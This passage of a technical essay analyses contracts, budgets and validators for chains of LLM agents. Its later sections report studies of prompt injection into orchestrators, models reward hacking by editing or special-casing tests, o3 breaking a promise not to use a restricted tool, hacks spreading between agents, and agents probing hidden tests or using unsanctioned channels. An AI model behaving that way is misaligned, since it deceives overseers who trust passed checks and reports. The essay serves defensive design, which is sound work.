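A chain of agents can fail at its task even when every agent keeps its contract, because each agent's postconditions must also imply the next agent's preconditions. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a method from software and hardware design, each component has assumptions about what it receives and a guarantee about what it delivers if those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that assumes a policy service provides valid authorisation data, and guarantees refunds only within the authorised limit. Suppose a pricing agent guarantees a price of at least €9,000, and the next agent assumes that the price includes tax. Nothing ensures that it does. If it doesn't, the customer may receive a wrong total even though both agents kept their contracts, since an agent whose assumptions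 fail cannot violate its guarantee. A log showing that every contract was satisfied is therefore good evidence of a correct result only if the assumptions were also checked.

This approach is standard for verifying conventional parallel software, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls adapting it to agents with unpredictable outputs an open challenge. Bhardwaj has made the most detailed attempt so far.

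### Satisfying a contract most of the time

Bhardwaj replaces "the agent satisfies the contract" with a weaker statement that has three parameters: a probability p, a tolerance δ and a recovery window of k steps. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session of fixed length if, given that the preconditions held at the start:

- with probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step
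- with probability at least p, whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

In a contract with ten soft constraints, p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, if two soft constraints fail at step 4, the agent must restore at least one by step 7. But a single soft constraint can fail at every step of every session, because meeting nine out of ten is within the tolerance. An author who cares about a particular rule should make it a hard constraint. The 95% probability applies to each of the two statements separately, so the chance that both hold may be as low as 90%.

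A lemma shows how much recovery helps. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 gets through 100 steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time. If recovery corrects 95% of violations, the chance that none goes uncorrected is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. This linear formula is a lower bound. Under the lemma's assumptions, the exact figure is 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1%, and the probability still falls exponentially as steps are added, though much more slowly than without recovery. Bhardwaj instead describes recovery as turning exponential decay into linear decay.

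### The drift bound

An agent can also move away from its contract gradually. Bhardwaj measures this with a *drift* score D between 0 and 1, which combines the share of violated constraints with the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and the mix in an approved reference run. The model for how D changes over time is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the constant natural rate of drift, γD is the rate of recovery, which increases with drift, and σ dW is random noise. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model for a noisy quantity that tends to return to an average. Drift and recovery balance when α = γD, so the long-run average of D is α/γ. Its variance is σ²/(2γ), and the probability that D exceeds its average by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). With α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.02, average drift is 0.1 and the probability that drift exceeds 0.2 is at most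 0.7%.

Drift settles around an average of α/γ for any positive γ. The abstract gives γ > α as the condition for bounded drift, but this only keeps the average below 1, which is already the highest possible score. With α = 0.19 and γ = 0.2, the condition holds, yet average drift is 0.95. A more useful design rule follows from the theorem. To keep average drift at or below a chosen limit, γ must be at least α divided by that limit, so a limit of 0.2 needs a γ at least five times as large as α. Keeping drift itself below the limit with a chosen probability requires an extra margin in γ for noise.

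All of this is correct for the equation, but only experiments can show whether agents behave like it.

### Four conditions for a chain

For a chain in which agent A passes its result to agent B, Bhardwaj proves that the two contracts combine into one for the whole chain under four conditions:

1. *Compatible interfaces.* A's output has a type that B accepts.
2. *Discharged assumptions.* A's postcondition, together with a condition on the handoff itself, implies B's precondition.
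3. *Consistent governance.* B's policies don't forbid any action that A's policies allow.
4. *Independent recovery.* After any corrective action by A, B's precondition still holds.

The interface condition is easy to check with a schema. The assumption condition is harder, because nobody can prove that one plain-language condition implies another. A validator can avoid the proof by testing B's preconditions on each actual message. B then never starts from an input that fails a check, but the chain may stop, so the guarantee is weaker than the theorem's. The validator can also handle recovery by rerunning B's preconditions after a repair. This catches the error if, for example, the pricing agent repairs a quote by moving the delivery date past the customer's deadline.

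Consistent governance is much less plausible, since agents in a chain usually have different permissions on purpose. In Ana's case, one agent could read the legal archive and another could email the vendor, and security depended on neither being able to do both. The condition rules out this arrangement because the archive agent has a permission that the sending agent lacks. An appendix uses a milder version, which requires only that the combined policies not conflict. In practice, a designer would do better to apply each policy to its own agent and only the shared prohibitions to the whole chain.

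The proof has a related gap. The combined contract requires both agents' invariants to hold throughout the chain, but the proof establishes each agent's invariants only while that agent is working. For example, "No email has gone to the customer" is a reasonable invariant for the pricing agent, but the agent that writes to the customer violates it when it sends the email.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), which is about security controls, gives a different list of sufficient conditions. One requires every security-critical field to pass along the chain unchanged unless an independent check justifies the change. Another lets authority grow only through a separately authenticated grant. Bhardwaj's four conditions include no equivalent of the first. A chain could therefore meet all four and still lose a blocker between two agents, as happened in Sun and colleagues' handoffs, unless the handoff condition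 included the blocker.

Bhardwaj's theorem covers only agents that work one after another, so it does not apply to an orchestrator that runs several sub-agents in parallel or sends work back for correction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with a method that works for every arrangement of agents.

### Agents that share a model

The probabilistic version of the theorem needs a fifth condition, that B's success on a compliant input doesn't depend on what happened inside A. The chain then satisfies its contract with probability at least

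p(A) × p(handoff) × p(B),

and the tolerances add up. Bhardwaj's example has five agents at 95% and four handoffs at 98%, which gives 71.4%. Without any assumption about dependence, the same overall rates guarantee 67%.

The paper's two remarks on shared models contradict each other. According to one, the product is too high if the agents run on the same model, because they may fail together. According to the other, in the appendix, the product is conservative when successes and failures coincide. The appendix is right for a chain in which every agent must succeed, for the reason given in the ten-handoff example. The product is too high only if A's success makes B's failure more likely, for instance because A meets its postconditions with long, heavily qualified answers that B tends to misread.

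Shared errors do harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistake. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model each tried to interpret a teammate's behaviour. For the Claude models tested, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and for GPT-5.4-mini 3.5 times as often. Mixing models helped a little. Four different Claude models jointly misread a teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus, even though the models in the mixed group were individually less accurate. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors agree more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

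Sharing context can also make agents more likely to succeed or fail together. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compared agents that answered independently with agents arranged in chains or debates, and found that exchanging messages often had this effect. It varied between benchmarks, with stronger correlations on factual questions than on school mathematics. A second attempt or a model-graded check therefore improves a chain's reliability less than multiplying error rates suggests, particularly if the checker reads the same conversation as the agent it checks. An error in the shared input, such as a discount limit that the orchestrator misread, is worse because every agent can satisfy its contract while the result is wrong.

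The follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), drops the independence assumption and aims to certify a chain's reliability from measured dependence between agents.

### What Bhardwaj's experiments measured

The experiments covered 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors. Newer models have since replaced all seven. Every session had a single financial-advice agent, so none tested a chain. Bhardwaj tested composition only on 50 pre-written traces based on a three-stage loan process. The software found every annotated violation, which confirms that it follows its own rules.

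The main comparison used 420 sessions of six turns each. Agents with a contract had its rules in their prompt, a monitor checked every turn, and the model got one chance to correct a soft violation. Agents without a contract had only a description of the task area. GPT-4o-mini judged both groups against the same 12 constraints.

| Model | Hard constraints met, with contract | Hard constraints met, without | Soft violations per session, with contract | Soft violations per session, without |
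|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 6.50 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 6.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 98.9% | 98.6% | 6.77 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.7% | 5.23 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 83.8% | 6.83 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 5.57 | 0.00 |

Compliance with hard constraints was between 88% and 100% with a contract, but the average without one differed by only 1.2 percentage points. The monitor logged hard violations but did not block them, so any improvement probably came from telling the model the rules, which a prompt can do without a contract system.

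These percentages also can't be used as values of p in the chain formula, because they are average shares of constraints met, while p is the probability that a session has no hard violations. With a contract, Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 hard violations per session and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.93. The results tables don't include the share of sessions with no hard violations.

Bhardwaj's main finding is that agents with contracts detect 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts "miss entirely". An unmonitored agent detects nothing by definition, so the finding is informative only if the violations were there to detect. To check this, Bhardwaj later ran the sessions without contracts through the same evaluator and found at most 0.3 violations per session. The agents without contracts therefore did not miss five or six violations per session. Either the agents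 with contracts broke the soft rules far more often, perhaps because of the longer prompt, or the evaluation treated the two groups differently.

The evidence on drift is also weak. In 240 sessions of 12 turns, average drift with a contract stayed below 0.2 for each of the four models tested, but agents without a contract received no drift score, so there is no baseline. GPT-5.2's drift also doesn't fit the theory. It stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, whereas a process that starts below its long-run average should on average rise fastest at the beginning and then level off.

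Another experiment removed parts of the contract one at a time. Disabling recovery, which is supposed to supply the pull γ, left average drift and the number of soft violations unchanged to the last published digit in all four models. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description, in which the sessions are independent runs and a corrected answer replaces the original before scoring.

The reported overhead of under 10 milliseconds per action covers evaluating the rules but not converting an agent's text into values the rules can test. In these experiments, that conversion required a call to GPT-4o-mini on every turn, which takes far longer. Independent replication would settle many of these questions, but Bhardwaj makes the release of the software and benchmark conditional on the pending patent.

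### Budgets that add up

Limits on resource use combine more easily than probabilities of success. Ye and Tan's *conservation rule* limits the total budget a parent agent gives its sub-agents to the parent's own budget. The rule applies separately to each resource and at every level of delegation.

Suppose an orchestrator has 100,000 tokens. It keeps 10,000 in reserve and gives 40,000 to a researcher, 30,000 to an analyst and 20,000 to a writer. If the analyst delegates, its sub-agents must share the 30,000. If the researcher finishes after using 25,000 tokens, the unused 15,000 go back to the reserve, which then holds 25,000 for whichever agent needs more. Unlike the reliability calculation, this one doesn't depend on whether the agents make the same mistakes.

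Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing a total budget of 100,000 tokens, and recorded no violations. In one of these trials, the runaway agent used 56,000 tokens against its budget of 40,000, so the rule can hold for the group even when one agent exceeds its share.

Several agents can also overshoot their budgets at once, since the monitor receives a call's token count only when the call ends. Suppose each of the three agents has 1,000 tokens left and starts a call that uses 20,000. Together they overshoot by 57,000 tokens, far more than the original reserve. A stricter monitor would block a call unless the remaining budget covered the most it could use, which requires a cap on the length of the model's output. The agents could then not exceed the limit, but each would stop with its last 1,000 tokens unused.

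A token limit also doesn't guarantee a result. On 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan limited agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and compared them with agents that had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

### Budgets after crashes and lost messages

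A correct allocation can still lead to overspending if a message gets lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a parent may authorise two payments and allots one each to agents A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller times out, assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the parent.
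4. B receives the returned unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original request goes through after all.

The system has now made three payments on a budget of two, although every allocation obeyed the conservation rule. A longer timeout wouldn't help, because a request that never ran looks the same from outside as one whose reply is late. An idempotency key wouldn't help either, because it stops A's payment from happening twice, but B's extra payment is a separate one with its own key.

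Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep uncertain spending on the books. Before an agent sends a request, the system reserves the most that it could cost. After that, the amount becomes available again only if the payment service returns a receipt for a smaller sum, or proves that the request did not run and never will. If neither arrives, the amount stays charged, permanently if necessary. At every moment,

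available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued.

After step 3 in the example, one unit would be spent and one uncertain, so B could not make another payment.

Zhu and Wang also prove that if a network failure cuts two agents off from each other while one shared payment remains, no design can let each agent approve it alone and also prevent both from paying. Neither agent can tell whether the other has received a request, so if both are asked, both pay. The parent therefore has to assign the payment to one agent before the failure, and the other must refuse even if the first never uses it.

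Zhu and Wang checked a small model of the protocol with two units of budget and two agents, and found no violation in any of its 16,592 reachable states. They also ran ten scenarios on real databases, forcibly killing processes nine times. All ten stayed within the budget, while a version that refunded after a timeout failed as expected. The tests involved no language models or outside payment services, and the proofs assume that every payment goes through a gateway that reports outcomes truthfully. If a service can't confirm what happened to a request, the budget won't be overspent but may gradually become unusable. That tradeoff is reasonable for payments, but for tokens, where a small overrun does little harm, a simple refund after a timeout may be better.

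## Tampering, injected instructions and gamed checks

A validator applies the contract it receives to the results that reach it. Even if its code has no bugs, the 10% discount limit in the pricing contract can fail in four ways:

- Someone changes the limit to 40% after the orchestrator has sent the contract.
- The orchestrator itself writes 40% into the contract, for instance because a line in a customer's email told it to.
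- The pricing agent notices that any price from €9,000 up passes, and quotes €9,000 without working out a price.
- The pricing agent sends the quote by a route that the validator doesn't cover.

A signature on the contract helps only against tampering with the message. Injected instructions and gamed checks need different remedies, and a valid signature can make a wrong contract look more trustworthy than it is.

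### Signing the requirements

Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the company Accentrust, tested signatures on synthetic office requests, such as giving a vendor access to a network. Each request had three settings to decide, two mandatory requirements, and preferences that favored breaking one of those requirements. Only the orchestrator read the request. It passed the requirements to two sub-agents and a *merger*. The sub-agents proposed values for their own settings, and the merger made the final decision.

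In the arrangement with signatures, a run went as follows:

1. The orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a condition that code can evaluate. For "If 'security_review' is 1, then 'vendor_vpn' must be 0", the condition is `security_review == 1 implies vendor_vpn == 0`.
2. Code dropped any item whose quotation did not appear in the request or whose condition was not valid.
3. Code signed the remaining list, called the *manifest*, with a key that no model ever saw.
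4. Code checked the signature on arrival and ended the run if it didn't match.
5. After the merger had decided, code evaluated every condition. If one failed, the merger got one chance to repair the decision.
6. If the repaired decision also failed, the system failed closed and carried out nothing.

The researchers compared this with four other handoffs: free text, JSON with a separate entry for each requirement, the same JSON with a model checking the final decision, and an unsigned manifest with the same code checks. The free-text and plain JSON versions had no check on the decision.

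In the first of three attacks, a relay between the agents rewrote a requirement, for example by turning "must" into advice. In the second, a sub-agent received a false notice that the requester had revised the requirement. In the third, the merger received a note calling the requirement advisory. An *unsafe commit* is a decision that the system carries out even though it breaks a requirement. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the rate of unsafe commits under attack fell from 69.4% with plain JSON to 9.0% with the signed manifest. The table gives the rates for each condition, with 48 runs per cell.

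| Condition | Free text | Plain JSON | JSON and model checker | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay shortens the handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay rewrites a requirement | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| False notice to a sub-agent | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False note to the merger | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

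The fall from 69.4% to 9.0% combines the effects of the signature and the checks. The two manifest columns separate these effects, and their results differ only when the relay rewrites a requirement. In that case, the code enforced the forged version if the manifest was unsigned and rejected every forgery if it was signed, which any working signature scheme guarantees. In all other cases, the improvement over plain JSON came from checking the decision.

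Much of the improvement also came from the system refusing to act. With no attack, the signed manifest led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, the same as plain JSON, and to no decision in 39.6%. When the relay rewrote a requirement, the signed system completed no tasks, so an attacker who can change messages can still stop the work.

Of the 61 first decisions that broke a requirement after a false notice or note, the code caught 78.7% and a model checker caught 59.0%. The model judged the same decisions as the code but had no influence on the outcome, and it raised more false alarms. The code's misses came from errors in the manifest, since it can only test the conditions it receives. When the researchers supplied a correct manifest, there were no unsafe commits in any experimental condition.

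Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, needed the manifest less. With plain JSON and no attack, they made unsafe commits in only 2.8% and 8.3% of runs, with 36 runs each. The signed manifest raised these rates to 11.1% and 16.7%, apparently because the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had copied or translated wrongly. These differences are small in absolute terms, and the researchers did not test them for significance. For both models, the signed manifest reduced unsafe commits only when the relay rewrote a requirement. In that case, plain JSON led to unsafe commits in 83.3% and 100% of runs, and the signed manifest led to none.

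Signatures are most useful where handoffs pass through systems that the team doesn't control. However, a relay that reformats a signed manifest breaks the signature even if the meaning stays the same. The A2A protocol supports signed agent cards but, according to Chen and colleagues, has no signature field for messages or results, so developers would have to add one.

### When the contract is wrong before anyone signs it

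Chen and colleagues then attacked the orchestrator's input by adding one line to the text that the orchestrator read before writing the manifest. The line withdrew a requirement, reworded it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that the agent is only supposed to read.

The rate of unsafe commits with the signed manifest rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In all 76 unsafe commits, the manifest was already wrong when the code signed it. The signatures were valid but proved only that the orchestrator had produced the manifest. The check on quotations didn't help much either, because the injected sentence was in the text the orchestrator had received.

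This is why Chen and colleagues call extraction, the step from the request to the manifest, the *trust boundary*. The request text may contain anything, but after extraction every part of the system treats the manifest as the user's wishes. The signature protects it, the validator enforces it, and the merger repairs its decision to match it. If the injected line changes the discount limit to 40%, the system will protect and enforce the 40% limit. After extraction, only a check that goes back to the original request can catch the error.

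The experiment used three fixed injections and small models. In an exploratory run of 12 tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, unsafe commits rose from 8.3% to 75.0%. A flagship model might resist these injections better, and an attacker who adapts the wording would probably do more damage, but the study tested neither.

A contract can also be wrong without an attacker. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a checking program, written by the model Qwen3.7 Plus, that passed all of the model's own tests but rejected four of nine correct results. The program required a value that the tool's definition made optional. The model had included that value in every positive test, so the tests could not reveal the mistake. Tests of a postcondition should therefore also vary whatever the contract allows to vary. Besanson warns that a system with a wrong rule can still be fully auditable, but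 "against the wrong specification".

### Checks on the extraction

Chen and colleagues propose eight rules for the step before signing:

- *Provenance.* Every item must point to the text that supports it.
- *Origin.* The system keeps the user's own words separate from forwarded or retrieved text, and nothing from the latter becomes mandatory without confirmation.
- *Kind.* An item counts as mandatory only if its source contains a word such as "must" or "never", or the user confirms it.
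- *Completeness.* Code searches the request for such words and reports any that no item covers.
- *Binding.* An exception must refer to the rule it modifies.
- *Confirmation.* A person confirms requirements that authorise irreversible or external effects.
- *Abstention.* If a check fails, the system signs nothing and returns the names of the failed checks.
- *Audit.* The signed record includes a fingerprint of the request and the results of the checks.

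The researchers turned six of the rules into a program, leaving out confirmation and audit, and applied it to the recorded runs. It blocked all 76 unsafe commits that followed an injection. Every one violated the completeness rule, because the user's original sentence, with its "must", was still in the request but no valid item in the manifest covered it any longer. Labels for the origin of the text did not change any decision.

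The program also refused many requests that contained no injection. The table shows what would have happened to them without it.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 45.8% (22 of 48) | 11.1% (4 of 36) | 22.2% (8 of 36) |
| Would have ended in an unsafe commit | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Would have ended without a decision anyway | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Would have ended correctly | 4 | 1 | 0 |

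Only five of the 34 refusals stopped a correct decision, so the refusals did less harm than their rates suggest, though each may still need a person's attention. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate was so high mainly because it often listed the team's preferences as mandatory requirements.

The perfect score against injections is a best case because the researchers took some of the program's word lists from the same templates as the attacks. An attacker who leaves the original sentence in place and changes only the number in the condition would get past the program. The requests without injections also contained no forwarded text, so the test could not measure how often the origin rule would interfere with ordinary work.

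Chen and colleagues also suggest running a second, independent extraction and comparing the two lists item by item. Reading the discount limit from the customer database avoids the extraction step.

### Meeting the postcondition without doing the task

A sub-agent can also look for an easy way to pass the contract's checks without altering the contract. In training, this is called *reward hacking*, where the model exploits a gap between what a grader measures and what the developers want. A postcondition is also a grader and can have the same gaps.

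Some models seem to learn to do what they believe the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded one style of code and that users preferred another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style that its grader supposedly rewards, the model is *reward-seeking*. Giving users the opposite preference to the grader matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

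They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

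| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

o3 is an old model, and these versions never went to users, so the percentages are poor estimates for a current sub-agent. The trend is still relevant to contracts. A reward-seeking sub-agent and a conscientious one return the same work as long as the postconditions cover everything the parent wants. They behave differently when something is missing, and a clean record of passed checks can't tell the parent which of the two it has.

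Programming offers the clearest evidence of gamed checks, because researchers can build tasks that models can pass only by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the models to follow the specification. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one realistic set. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

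In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran similar but simpler tasks with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, all by adding a special case for the faulty test. Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with no warning, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and once when told not to write special cases for tests. Its success on honest tasks didn't change. A contract should therefore explicitly forbid known shortcuts, even though the wording enforces nothing.

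When Ghosh also asked the models for a final report, all 55 reports from runs with a cheat disclosed the special case. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their special cases in 52 runs. A contract could easily include a required field for special cases and workarounds. The field might work less well in practice, because Ghosh told the models that the task was already finished, so an honest answer could not make them fail.

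Fixed rules caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, while a model judge caught all of them. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, but their requirements were exact formulas, which code evaluates perfectly if the formulas are right. A special case in a program can take many forms, and a model that reads the program can recognise one that no rule covers.

Gaming can spread from one agent to another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models in a setting where code could pass the tests by interfering with them. They then showed these models' programs to other agents as examples. With ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted code with a confirmed hack in 84.9% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The strategy also spread through plans written in plain language and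 through shared memory.

Several orchestrators assigned more work to the hacking agent than to an honest version of the same model, because they chose agents partly by their records of passed tests. An orchestrator that selects sub-agents by how often they meet their postconditions has the same weakness. It would need occasional stricter checks to correct those records.

Hu and colleagues also tested separate models as verifiers that accepted or rejected submissions. These verifiers blocked most hacks but rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the tests. If a model-graded check follows a deterministic one, it may therefore be better not to tell the model that the result has already passed.

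### Whether sub-agents should see their postconditions

One response to gaming is to hide the checks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the models solved fewer of the tasks that could be done without cheating. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored performance on those tasks. It stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases to pass them.

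The case for hiding checks is strongest when they cover only some examples of what the parent wants. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query. Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One 2,900-line "compiler" had stored the answers to the visible tests.

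Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI count the whole difference between the two scores as reward hacking. That is too broad, since an agent can build each feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. Either way, passing the visible checks makes the work look better to a parent agent than it is.

One reason to show a sub-agent the checks is Meyer's rule against hidden clauses. Another is that it can't repair a failure it doesn't understand. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents extended software over a series of requests. Visible tests for behaviour that had to keep working raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Part of the benefit came from names and conventions that the tests revealed, which a good contract would have stated anyway. According to *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, if all the tests are hidden,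 the instructions may have to become excessively detailed to make up for the missing feedback.

Hidden checks don't always stay hidden, either. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists reasoning about hidden tests as one way coding agents game their tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. Error messages can also reveal the answer. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), an agent could run the hidden tests on a wrong program and read the exact text required to pass.

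The last problem affects the pricing contract, whose failure report includes the expected value. This is harmless for POST-2, because the lowest permitted price is part of the rule. But if the validator tests a program on a secret example, the report should include the requirement that failed but not the correct answer.

*BackendForge* (2026) let agents ask a hidden verifier, which didn't reveal its tests, whether their work passed. With this feedback, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved seven of 56 tasks, up from two without it. In one of the 49 tasks that still failed, the agent gave up after its ninth failed check although it had more attempts left. The benchmark's designers also removed hidden tests that demanded anything the visible specification didn't clearly require.

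The evidence favours telling sub-agents every requirement and withholding only some of the examples that test it. If a postcondition covers every case, as a price limit does, withholding anything is not useful. The pricing agent that always quotes €9,000 has found a gap in the contract. Hiding the minimum price would not close that gap, because the agent could work out the figure from a few failed quotes. A better postcondition would compare the price with the company's discount table.

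Sub-agents also need a way to report a faulty task instead of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag such a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This supports accepting "contract disputed" as an outcome.

### Routes around the validator

These measures work only if the handoff reaches the validator. Besanson's rule of *enforcement completeness* requires every action an agent can take to pass through at least one suitable check. A direct call that bypasses the checks breaks the rule even if the action would have passed them. The idea comes from the *reference monitor* in computer security, a component that must control every access to a protected resource, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse.

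Every channel between agents must therefore pass through the validator or be closed. Besides sending a reply message, the pricing agent might write to a shared folder, a common memory or a database that the next agent reads. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, shared memory was enough to pass on a way of cheating, so a validator that checked only messages would have missed it.

Telling an agent to use only the approved channel is the weakest way to enforce that rule. In Besanson's ranking, code in the orchestrator is stronger than a prompt, but an agent may find a way around it. A tool that refuses the call is stronger still, and the strongest option is to enforce the rule outside the agent's process, for instance in network rules or account permissions. The pricing agent should therefore have no permission to send email and no write access to the folder where the next agent looks for quotes.

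Designers can check coverage by listing everything each agent can write and everything each other agent can read. Any overlap is a possible handoff. They can then test each route by sending a result that should be rejected and confirming that it doesn't arrive. Attempts to use a closed route are also worth recording, though they aren't always suspicious. When Ghosh ran agents in containers without a network connection, some tried to go online during honest tasks, in several cases only to install a common software library.

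METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated over an unsanctioned channel, so intending agents to be isolated does not ensure that they are.
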